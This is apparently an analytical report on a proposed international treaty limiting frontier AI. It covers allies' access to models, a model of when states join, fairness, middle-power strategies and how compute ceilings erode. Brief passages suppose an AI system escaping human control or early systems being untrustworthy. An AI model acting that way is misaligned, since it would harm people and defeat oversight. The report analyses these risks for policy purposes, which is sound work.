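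Washington has made a bigger promise to the United Arab Emirates, that it can keep buying American chips as long as it meets agreed security terms. Officials called this promise "ironclad", but Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, points out that it is neither a law nor a general pledge. A later administration could drop it, though breaking such a public promise would hurt the United States diplomatically.

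Access to models is cheaper to provide and much easier to withdraw. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition whose rules would cover access to advanced models, and some allied leaders discussed a channel for trusted partners. Chavez proposes that the United States limit its power to cut allies off. It could cut them off only for specific reasons, such as the theft of model weights or the diversion of technology to banned users, and would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem. Systems that allies rely on for essential public services would keep running during a cut-off.

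The leading countries could reassure allies more durably by giving up the ability to restrict their access. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal on purpose. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it promised to build future satellites without that ability. The AI equivalent would be to give a country the model weights, or chips it could use without anyone else's permission. This would be far more reliable than an online account, but the leading countries would lose control over how the weights or chips were used. A treaty meant to stop frontier AI from spreading could therefore hardly make this its main benefit.

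Shared revenue would compensate countries more directly for an industry they agreed not to build, but proposals are vague about who would pay and how much. For example, a 1% levy on the $700 billion that five American companies expected to spend on capital projects in 2026 would raise $7 billion. Divided equally, that would give each of the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the United Nations, about $52 million. The American government has so far kept such money, including its 15% share of certain chip sales to China.

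The leaders could also promise to defend members against attack. Countries will remember that Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after the United States, Britain and Russia gave it security assurances in 1994, and that Russia invaded it 20 years later. A promise to warn members about software flaws and help fix them would be more modest but easier to believe, because the leaders usually run the same software.

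The leading countries can offer others seats in governance without spending money, though they give up some control by doing so. China has been the more generous of the two leading countries in offering seats. Twenty-nine countries have joined its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as founding members, according to *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune. President Xi Jinping also pledged 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years. That is only about seven a year for each G77 member, so for now the attraction of China's offer is mostly political.

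### How the nuclear powers kept their promise

The nuclear powers also offered technology in return for restraint. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments give uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for peaceful uses. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957 but never became the large supplier he had described. Its reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan received its first uranium in 2019.

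The United States shared nuclear technology directly, training foreign scientists and supplying research reactors to dozens of countries, including Iran and Pakistan. Some of the knowledge it shared later helped weapons programmes, which is one reason to expect the leaders in AI to be more cautious.

The NPT turned the offer into a legal promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. South Korea, for example, joined in 1975, learned to build reactors from foreign designs and eventually sold four to the United Arab Emirates. But only about 30 countries have nuclear power today. Many poorer members have mainly received help with medicine, farming and water through the IAEA, which pays for much of it from voluntary contributions.

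After India's 1974 nuclear test, suppliers also narrowed the promise by becoming reluctant to sell equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, even to treaty members that had kept the rules. In 2008 they exempted India from their main restriction on nuclear trade, although India was still outside the treaty. Countries that had renounced nuclear weapons had reason to question what they had gained by doing so.

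The five recognised nuclear powers have done worse on their promise to pursue disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but all five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the treaty took effect.

The Express Tribune essay argues that the United States leased its nuclear expertise rather than sharing it, and could always withdraw it. It cites decades of American sanctions on Pakistan. Pakistan was building a bomb outside the NPT, so its case doesn't show the nuclear powers cheating a loyal member of the treaty. The comparison with AI still works, because a foreign university that builds its research around an American model could also lose access to it.

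A country that rents access to AI from abroad is easier to cut off than one that has bought a nuclear reactor. A country with a reactor can store fuel for years and train its own engineers, so the supplier cannot shut the reactor down overnight. By contrast, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on the day it received the order. Chips are more like reactors, because they keep working after delivery unless someone has built in a way to disable them. A cautious government should therefore value delivered chips more than the same amount of computing rented from abroad.

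### When a state would join

A simple inequality brings these gains and losses together. Let *B* be the value of the benefits a treaty promises and *q* the chance that the leaders deliver them. *S* is the security a country gains by joining. *V* is the value of a successful frontier programme of its own, after costs, *p* is the chance that the programme succeeds, and *C* is the cost of the penalties outside the treaty. The country joins if

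$$qB+S>pV-C$$

Talvia and Corvenia are invented countries. Talvia is lower-income, with good universities but no AI company. Corvenia is rich and industrial, with one strong developer and a fair number of chips. The figures are also invented and are in billions of dollars over ten years. Corvenia appears twice, before and after the leaders suddenly cut off foreign access to their best models.

| | Talvia | Corvenia before the cut-off | Corvenia after the cut-off |
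|---|---|---|---|
| Promised benefit, *B* | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Chance of delivery, *q* | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Security gained, *S* | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Value of own programme, *V* | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Chance of success, *p* | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Penalties outside, *C* | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| Value of joining, *qB* + *S* | 14 | 74 | 56 |
| Value of staying out, *pV* − *C* | −4 | 70 | 70 |
| Decision | Joins | Joins | Stays out |

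Talvia would join even if it expected no benefits and no extra security, because zero is still better than −4. Leaders could therefore get many countries like Talvia to join while giving them nothing, so a long list of members would not prove that the terms were fair.

Corvenia could decide either way, and the cut-off changes its decision even though the offer stays the same. The leaders could win it back by raising the promised benefit from 60 to more than 83, or the penalties from 50 to more than 64. They could also tighten the chip embargo enough to reduce Corvenia's chance of success from 30% to 26%, which helps explain why so many designs concentrate on chips.

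In practice, these quantities affect each other. A cut-off also makes an independent programme more valuable, because the programme gives a country AI that nobody else can switch off. If Corvenia now valued its programme at 450 instead of 400, staying out would be worth 85. Restoring its trust to the old level would make joining worth only 74, so the leaders would have to improve the offer as well. Heavier penalties can backfire in the same way, since a government that has just been threatened may doubt the promises that come with the threat.

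Security is also easy to overcount. Talvia is safer if other countries hold back dangerous AI, whether or not it joins, so *S* should include only the security that its own membership adds. Membership may add almost none for a country with no prospect of building frontier AI, unless the treaty reserves some protection for members. It could add a lot for Corvenia, because other capable countries might refuse to join if Corvenia did.

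*V* depends heavily on how much better the best models are than the cheap ones. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls this gap the "frontier premium". When it is small, a country can do well with open-weight models and has little reason to build its own. If it grows, exclusion hurts more, and the leaders have more reason and more ability to restrict access. It would therefore be easiest to win support for a treaty while the premium is small, though governments might also see the least need for one then.

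### The fairness dispute

The inequality predicts whether a government will sign, but not whether the terms are just. Critics object first to the permanent hierarchy a treaty could create. India's foreign-policy adviser Jaswant Singh called the nuclear order "nuclear apartheid" in 1998 because a few countries had kept the weapons they told others to renounce. A two-tier AI treaty would repeat that division in a technology with far more civilian uses. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, told Nolan that AI sovereignty was a matter of "equitable world order" and warned against two hegemons each controlling part of the world.

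The Express Tribune essay makes a similar case for the Global South. It contrasts America's stated aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" with its offer of "sovereign AI" to partners, who would have to use American chips and models on American terms. The essay describes this as sovereignty that Washington grants and can take back.

Chinese leaders use the same complaint to win support. Xi described the new organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South" and asked for fairer global rules on AI. Premier Li Qiang presents AI as a public good. But in the same month, Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models. The MIRI draft would also make China one of two countries with a permanent veto, and an offer like that might weaken Beijing's objection to hierarchy.

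Even when a government signs willingly, its people may not have consented. An unelected government could trade away its people's chance to develop frontier AI for chips, then use those chips to surveil them. If a government refused to sign and a hospital lost access to a useful model as a result, its patients would be harmed by a decision they had no part in. Most treaties bind people who never agreed to them, but few would restrict such a widely useful technology for so long.

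Concentration of power adds to both complaints. Whoever controls access to the best models can use that control to win concessions on trade, military bases or votes at the United Nations. As far as is publicly known, the United States did not do this in June 2026. But a junior member would still have to consider that it could each time they disagreed, and might concede without anyone making a threat.

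Supporters of restriction reply that excluded countries have as much to lose from uncontrolled spread as anyone else. A virus designed with an AI model would spread beyond the country that built the model, and poorer countries have fewer hospitals and weaker cyber defences. If an AI system escaped human control, it would also harm people who had never had access to it. The nuclear order partly supports this argument. Brazil and Argentina are both safer because neither has the bomb.

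The shared danger is a good reason for a country like Talvia to want limits on dangerous AI, but it doesn't justify every kind of limit. Talvia is also in danger from systems built in California or Shenzhen, which a two-tier treaty would allow and a common-limit treaty would not. Nor does the shared danger justify charging Talvia more for safe models or denying it a vote on which models count as safe.

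Supporters could answer that more votes would slow decisions, and that speed matters when a new model can change the danger within months. This is a fair argument for letting a small council act in an emergency, but a weaker one for letting it decide, year after year, who gets chips and on what terms, because those decisions can usually wait for a wider vote.

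## How countries outside the leading group can respond

Besides signing or refusing, a country that dislikes a treaty's terms can control something the leading countries need, align itself with one of them, build a model alone or with partners, rely on freely available models, or join other countries in demanding a say in decisions. The value of each response depends on how AI develops.

### Four futures

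In October 2026 Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, sorted possible futures by how fast frontier AI improves and by the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap, and the names of the other three scenarios suggest where they belong. The last two columns, which are not part of the Carnegie framework, apply it to a treaty.

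| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Would the leaders want a treaty? | Could it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Uncertain, since the front-runner could restrict access alone | Yes, while the chip embargo held |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Probably | Yes, with the best prospects of the four |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Yes, if they feared misuse or loss of control | Only as a common limit, agreed quickly |
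| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Probably not | Poorly, and it would achieve little |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Developers learn to block distillation and keep their methods secret, and American chip controls help widen the gap with China. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* suggests that the gap might never close, because once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves fastest.

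In that world, restrictions are almost certain, with or without a treaty. Washington could withhold models under its own law, as it did in June 2026, and would have little reason to accept a common limit while its lead was growing. Each year China would want such a limit more and have less to offer in exchange. Unless American leaders came to fear their own systems, the most likely treaty would be a two-tier one on American terms.

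Tiered Access gives governments more time. A country could not catch up by downloading a free model, and parliaments could ratify the rules before they went out of date. These conditions most closely resemble those in which governments negotiated the NPT.

In Transform or Die, nearly every country can get a model close to the frontier, and countries compete by reorganising their economies around AI. A two-tier treaty would be pointless, because the lower tier would already have most of what the upper tier wanted to keep for itself. A common limit on training could still stop the next generation of models, but governments would have only months to agree on one.

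Adopt for Advantage is the calmest scenario. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. If countries competed mainly in this way, few governments would put much effort into restricting the supply of frontier AI.

At the end of 2026 progress is fast and open models trail by about half a year, which puts the world somewhere between the Transform or Die and Chokepoint World scenarios. If progress speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even while the lag in months stays constant. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that the pace of progress and the size of the gap are linked, because training with ever more compute may both speed up progress and favour the leading country.

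Restriction can sometimes work even when the gap is small. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) sorts possible futures by whether AI models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to make them. In the "Brent Crude AI" scenario, models are as interchangeable as oil, but only companies on the scale of Exxon can afford to produce them. Treaty inspectors would have only a few producers to watch, even though customers everywhere could buy much the same product.

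### Holding something the leaders need

The Netherlands, home to ASML and its EUV machines, is the clearest example of supply-chain leverage. Winter-Levy and colleagues think controlling a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the futures that are most threatening to middle powers.

Building a new chokepoint takes decades. Taiwan began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, and nobody knows which companies will matter as much in the 2030s. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends concentrating on one or two niches and blocking foreign takeovers of important companies. Britain did not block Google's purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind for over $500 million in 2014.

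Using suppliers such as ASML as leverage is risky for middle powers. The Dutch government does not fully control ASML's sales, because American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology. Brookings warns that middle powers would invite a confrontation if they used their suppliers this way. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, the Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht said he expected the United States to still hold the stronger position and have a reason to rebuild the industry at home.

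Leverage therefore works better as insurance against being cut off than as a threat. An American official who wanted to cut off Dutch hospitals from AI would have to consider that this might disrupt Dutch servicing of chip factories in Arizona. This should work fairly well for the few countries that already control a chokepoint, but a country without one is unlikely to gain much by trying to build one now.

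### A national model

South Korea has gone further than most middle powers in building its own models. Its government supports several groups of companies and makes them compete. By the science ministry's count, the country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Brookings considers this striking given South Korea's resources, but the models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

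Matching the leading group would be expensive. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that a leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, while the price of a leading cluster of chips will rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. The projections extrapolate from past growth and leave out salaries and the many experiments behind each successful run. Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026.

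A national model also doesn't remove dependence on foreign chips. Japan's Noetra project plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips to build models for robots and factories. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) cites a finding that Nvidia supplied the processors for 52% of the AI infrastructure projects that one think tank tracked worldwide.

South Korea and Japan have a good chance of building useful models for their own languages and industries, but they are unlikely to reach the frontier alone. Noetra expects its main robotics model around 2030, which suggests that even a specialised effort is slow.

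### The Oxford blueprint for a pooled project

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes Yoshua Bengio, think middle powers could reach the frontier together. The University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published their plan in November 2025. It relies on the fact that the cost of running a model rises with the number of users, but the cost of training it does not. Ten countries could therefore split one training bill and each pay for its own use.

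An October 2025 estimate puts the computing available to the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. It comes from a public list of large clusters that covers less than a tenth of the world's AI chips, so the totals are much too low and the ratios are rough.

In three months at 40% utilisation, even 79,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, nearly four times the estimate for GPT-5. But their owners would have to lend all of them to one project and stop their other work, and the project would have no spare chips for experiments.

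For later models, the blueprint relies on new European sites, including five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. That schedule has slipped. The European Commission opened the tender only in July 2026, for up to seven sites with up to €10 billion of public money. Brookings does not expect the first site to operate until about mid-2028.

The five biggest-spending American companies are expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the projected price of a leading 2028 cluster in about 11 days. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership need not match this spending, because DeepSeek and Mistral got fairly close to the frontier with less. But both companies were still behind it.

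The best-known figure in the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either came from a country other than the United States and China or were working in one. They took the 100 from Google Scholar profiles labelled "machine learning". A French researcher who has lived in California for 20 years would count among the 87, and so would an American working in Toronto. The figure therefore doesn't show how many researchers would move. Citations also favour older academics over the engineers who run large training jobs.

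Abecassis and colleagues leave several large questions open:

- whether more compute will keep producing better models, or whether new methods will matter more;
- whether the United States will keep selling the partnership its chips, as the plan assumes;
- whether members would license the finished models, share them through a central service or publish them;
- how to make the partnership move fast enough, since CERN and Airbus, two of its precedents, worked on much slower technologies.

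Dependence on American chips may be the most serious problem. According to Brookings, Washington could respond to a joint effort by attaching conditions to chip licences, imposing tariffs or using its security alliances to discourage members. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments they could not combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was apparently aimed at China's new AI organisation, but its wording could also cover a partnership between Europe and Japan.

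Brookings favours a narrower project in robotics, hospitals, power grids and other fields where buyers care who controls the system. The project would still need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and the likely public sources could provide only tens of billions. Government purchasing could cover part of the gap. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1% of that to the project's products would bring in €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender.

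How a joint project is organised matters as much as its funding. The Airbus programme had a company responsible for delivering aircraft and governments that placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud-computing initiative, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party had to deliver. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

Leicht sees promise in a pooled frontier project but thinks it probably won't happen. That seems right for a project meant to keep up with American companies. A partnership that accepted being a year or so behind and put one company in charge would have a better chance.

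### Using open models

Most countries will take the cheapest route and download models that others have built. In Uganda, the developer of Sunflower, a language model for local languages, started with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 but switched to Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, gives practical reasons for the change. Gemma's smaller versions cost about the same to train further, need less computing power to run and fit on phones. They can learn speech as well as text, which helps where many people cannot read.

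Munga concludes that African developers who use Chinese models are choosing an affordable product they can modify, and would use an American one if it suited them better. The same preferences appear on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, where developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen and 83,000 derived from Google's. Those totals cover all countries, including rich ones, and many of the models may have few users.

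Governments in the Global South can also choose among more suppliers than before. In *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Dhanani (2026) finds that India and the Gulf states are expanding their offers alongside China. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, see an opportunity for developing countries to work together. China is trying to organise some of this cooperation. According to CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South*, President Xi proposed an open-source AI community at a September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

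Relying on open models will probably work for translation, farming advice and office work. But a downloaded model becomes outdated, and Uganda cannot make Alibaba or Google release a successor. Countries with more money can reduce that risk by mixing suppliers. Japan, for example, buys American chips and cloud services while also paying for Japanese-language models for its government. Chatham House warns that such hedging takes a lot of technical skill and may make every supplier suspicious.

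### Choosing one leader

The United Arab Emirates aligned itself with the United States, becoming the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme. It used its money, energy and location to obtain chips and access to advanced models. Chatham House regards this as alignment from a position of strength, which most countries could not copy.

The Emirates now pass some of that technology on. In February 2026 the state-owned company G42 agreed to install a supercomputer in India, using chips from the American company Cerebras and Emirati money. The machine will operate under Indian data rules and has an announced capacity of eight exaflops, or 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. If those are 16-bit operations, the machine matches about 8,000 H100s, and a training run on it could exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling in under four days.

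India itself is getting large offers from American companies. In the opinion piece *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*, Ratna counts over $250 billion of AI deals announced in New Delhi. Even if these shrink, as announced deals often do, Uganda cannot expect anything comparable.

A country that aligns itself with one great power has little room to manoeuvre if that power's priorities change, and it may lose access to the other side's technology. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a great power that expects AI to decide wars will guard its systems closely, even from third countries, so that its rival cannot get them.

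Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that a country could make its access to AI more secure by hosting data centres for American AI companies in return for a guarantee, buying their shares, and using their products so widely that the companies would be hurt by cutting it off. These measures would give the country influence over the companies, but in June 2026 Anthropic had to obey the American government despite its strong commercial reasons to keep its foreign customers.

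Economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects to the whole approach for Europe. Leicht had suggested combining Europe's industrial data and skills with American frontier models, which Caffarra expects would leave European industry more captive. Her objection is strongest where a factory could not easily switch to another model, so a government should insist that factories be able to switch before it signs an agreement.

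### Bargaining for a seat

Countries without nuclear weapons had some success bargaining together over the NPT. The draft that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in 1967 mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. Mexico and other states at the Geneva talks demanded more, and the final treaty contains a binding article on disarmament negotiations and a stronger promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. The nuclear powers kept those promises poorly, but without the bargaining, other countries would have had less to hold them to.

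A coalition of countries outside the leading group could ask for council seats, guaranteed notice before a cut-off or a share of the inspectors. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Siyi Liu, 2026) recommends small groups of countries with complementary strengths. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Canada, for example, could agree more easily than 134 developing countries. Such a group would have a fair chance of changing a treaty's text but would be unlikely to get a veto. Its members would have to turn down better separate offers from Washington or Beijing, and most coalitions would break up over such offers.

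The coalition's members could also act as independent evaluators and neutral parties in verification, a role that *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation's call for research proposals, suggests for middle powers. Singapore has the technical skill and works with both leading powers, so Beijing might accept its inspectors more readily than Britain's. But chips have been smuggled through Singapore, which would count against it in Washington.

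For now, the leading countries mostly talk without the others. Gideon Rachman wrote in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed on nothing significant.

### Effects on a treaty, and who could block one

The same response can help one kind of treaty and damage another.

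| Response | Effect on a two-tier treaty | Effect on a common-limit treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain leverage | Strengthens it if the holders agree to enforce it, and can ruin it if they don't | The same |
| National model | Undermines it, because the lower tier would be building what it must renounce | Compatible below the ceiling |
| Pooled project | Creates a third power that would expect a place in the upper tier | Makes a third power's consent necessary, but gives inspectors one project to watch |
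| Open-weight models | Undermines it while leading developers keep publishing | Mostly compatible, since existing models stay legal |
| Alignment | Strengthens it if the patron supports it | Strengthens it if both leaders join |
| Joint bargaining | Slows the talks but may bring in reluctant members | The same |

National models are easier to fit into a treaty than the clusters that train them. Even if each of Noetra's chips were only as fast as an H100, together they could pass the MIRI ceiling in about 25 hours. Japan would have to let inspectors in, and other countries would watch whether it did. A pooled project's participation would matter even more. If the partnership were a year behind the leaders, a US–China pause could not safely last much longer than a year unless the partnership joined.

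When a Ugandan or Indian company builds on an open model such as Qwen, its government gains another reason to oppose a ban on publishing model weights. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the United States' chance to shape how AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking. Washington would find it easier to win support for limits on future models than for taking away tools that people already use.

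Of the countries outside the two leaders, Taiwan could do the most damage to a treaty alone. If it let TSMC keep supplying non-parties, they could have new chips within months, and an embargo by the other foundries could not make up for Taiwan's absence. The Netherlands could do similar damage more slowly, because a buyer of ASML's machines would need years to build a working chip factory around them. South Korea could do almost as much, but its high-bandwidth memory is useless to a country that cannot get processors.

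Taiwan relies on American protection, and American export rules apply to Dutch equipment, so neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is likely to refuse openly. Either could more plausibly delay signing until it got a council seat.

France controls no chokepoint but could still obstruct a treaty. It can veto enforcement in the UN Security Council, and the French company Mistral could publish model weights that a two-tier treaty was meant to contain. Neither Uganda nor Mexico could block anything alone. India could not stop a treaty either, since the NPT went ahead without it. But if India stayed out after installing American chips, the treaty would start with a large, capable country outside it.

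## How long restrictions can hold and how they end

Countries that cannot block a treaty may be able to wait it out, because a fixed limit on training compute gets weaker as training methods improve.

### How fast a fixed limit weakens

Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year. A model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, will need this much after *t* years:

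$$C(t)=\frac{10^{24}}{r^{t}}$$

Scher and colleagues assume a threefold fall each year. Since 3<sup>5</sup> is 243, the model would need only about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP after five years. It would slip below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where monitoring begins, after

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3}\approx 4.2\ \text{years}$$

At that point one H100 could train it in under ten months, and nobody would have to report the run. The limit of 16 unmonitored chips weakens just as quickly. To give the same protection, it would have to fall to about five chips after one year and about one after two and a half. Scher and colleagues warn that home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

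The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023, which covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, also based on 2024 research. Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10 times a year across all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60.

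The estimate of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least training compute that any model had used to reach each score on Artificial Analysis's index. On a weighted average across scores, that compute fell about 60-fold a year, but the median fall was 16-fold. Removing two suspect models cut the average to 44 and left the median unchanged. Trends for single scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. A critic in the discussion of the paper argued that this spread made the method unreliable, but still forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

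| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Compute needed after five years (FLOP) | Time to slip under 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 10<sup>19</sup> | 2 years |
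| 20 times | MIRI's overall estimate | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 18 months |
| 60 times | High end of Barnett's range | 10<sup>15</sup> | 13 months |

The fastest rate cannot last five years, because it would reduce the computation needed to 10<sup>15</sup> operations, which an H100 performs in about a second. But 13 months at that rate would be enough to make the monitoring threshold ineffective.

MIRI's figures measure how quickly developers match an ability that someone else has already reached. Access to a stronger model makes this easier, because developers can distil it or use it to write training data. Under a common limit, the strongest models they could learn from would be those built before the treaty, so progress would probably slow once they had matched them. Under a two-tier treaty, the leaders would keep producing stronger models to copy. In either case, assuming that an unadjusted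 limit lasts about two years would be safer than counting on four.

### What could speed this up

AI systems could take over much of AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. The share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research that each chip produces would both have to grow fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling required. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of such an acceleration.

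The model omits the compute needed for training and experiments, which a treaty would restrict. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes another factor that could slow AI development, the difficulty of dividing research among millions of AI workers and combining their results.

New methods could also weaken a limit suddenly and with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

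Developers can also improve results by using more computing power when a model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole, since a training limit does not count it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models became common. Barnett points out that if dangerous abilities require a lot of this computing power, only large, monitored clusters could supply it. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year, so small clusters can do more each year.

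Further training of a finished model takes even less compute, typically less than 1% of the original amount according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, that is less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is below the monitoring threshold.

### What could slow it down

A compute ceiling may itself slow research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much improved methods had helped models of different sizes. For tiny models trained with about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, the gain was only about eightfold, compared with an earlier study's estimate of 22,000-fold over a decade. Most of the gain at larger scales came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as training runs grow, so some future improvements might achieve little below the ceiling. However, the experiments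 stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the results for large models are extrapolations.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A ceiling on compute would do less to stop improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks account for much of recent progress.

Restricting research would help more directly. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, halving the pace of research would slow the fall to about 3.2-fold a year, and the limit would last four years instead of two. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. Secrecy helps less, because it delays outsiders only until they rediscover a method or someone leaks it.

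Treaty members could also keep lowering the limit. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Full reviews would happen every three years, and in that time a limit weakens 27-fold at a threefold annual rate or 1,000-fold at a tenfold annual rate. Each cut would bring more universities and small companies under inspection, so it would get harder to win support for the next one.

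A limit on what a model can do would not weaken as training became cheaper. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. But inspectors could measure perplexity only once training was under way, when a dangerous model might already exist. Perplexity also would not reflect gains from letting the same model reason for longer.

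### What a delay would be worth

A treaty that weakens after a few years could delay dangerous AI but not prevent it. The value of that delay depends on how dangerous AI is and what people do with the extra time.

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, because they think alignment, making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, may be very hard. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. Others expect AI systems to do much of the alignment research, in which case a short pause could be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, or untrustworthy.

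A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a five-year delay would cost 30 million lives. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than

$$\frac{30\ \text{million}}{8\ \text{billion}}\approx 0.4\ \text{percentage points}$$

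Someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept a five-year delay if they believe the work done in that time would remove even a small part of the risk, but someone who puts it at 0.1% should reject the delay however well people used the time. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, and the chance that a rival cheats would weaken it.

Governments would also judge a delay by their own fears and position. If their main fear is cyberattacks, even six months to repair software would be useful. A leading country worried about its rivals would value a delay that kept it ahead. A country in the lower tier would have to wait while the leading countries kept building the systems that might endanger it.

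Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody can yet prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, so a treaty signed once such a model exists would have to police the running of models as well as their training.

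### Finke's study of exit terms

A limit can also last too long. The compute ceiling is a rough proxy for danger, so members need a way to raise it when the danger has passed. In July 2026 Finke studied how they might do so, starting with the terms of nine earlier treaties.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | Two years, ending it for everyone | Japan gave notice, and it ended in 1936 |
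| NPT (1968) | 25 years, then permanent | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
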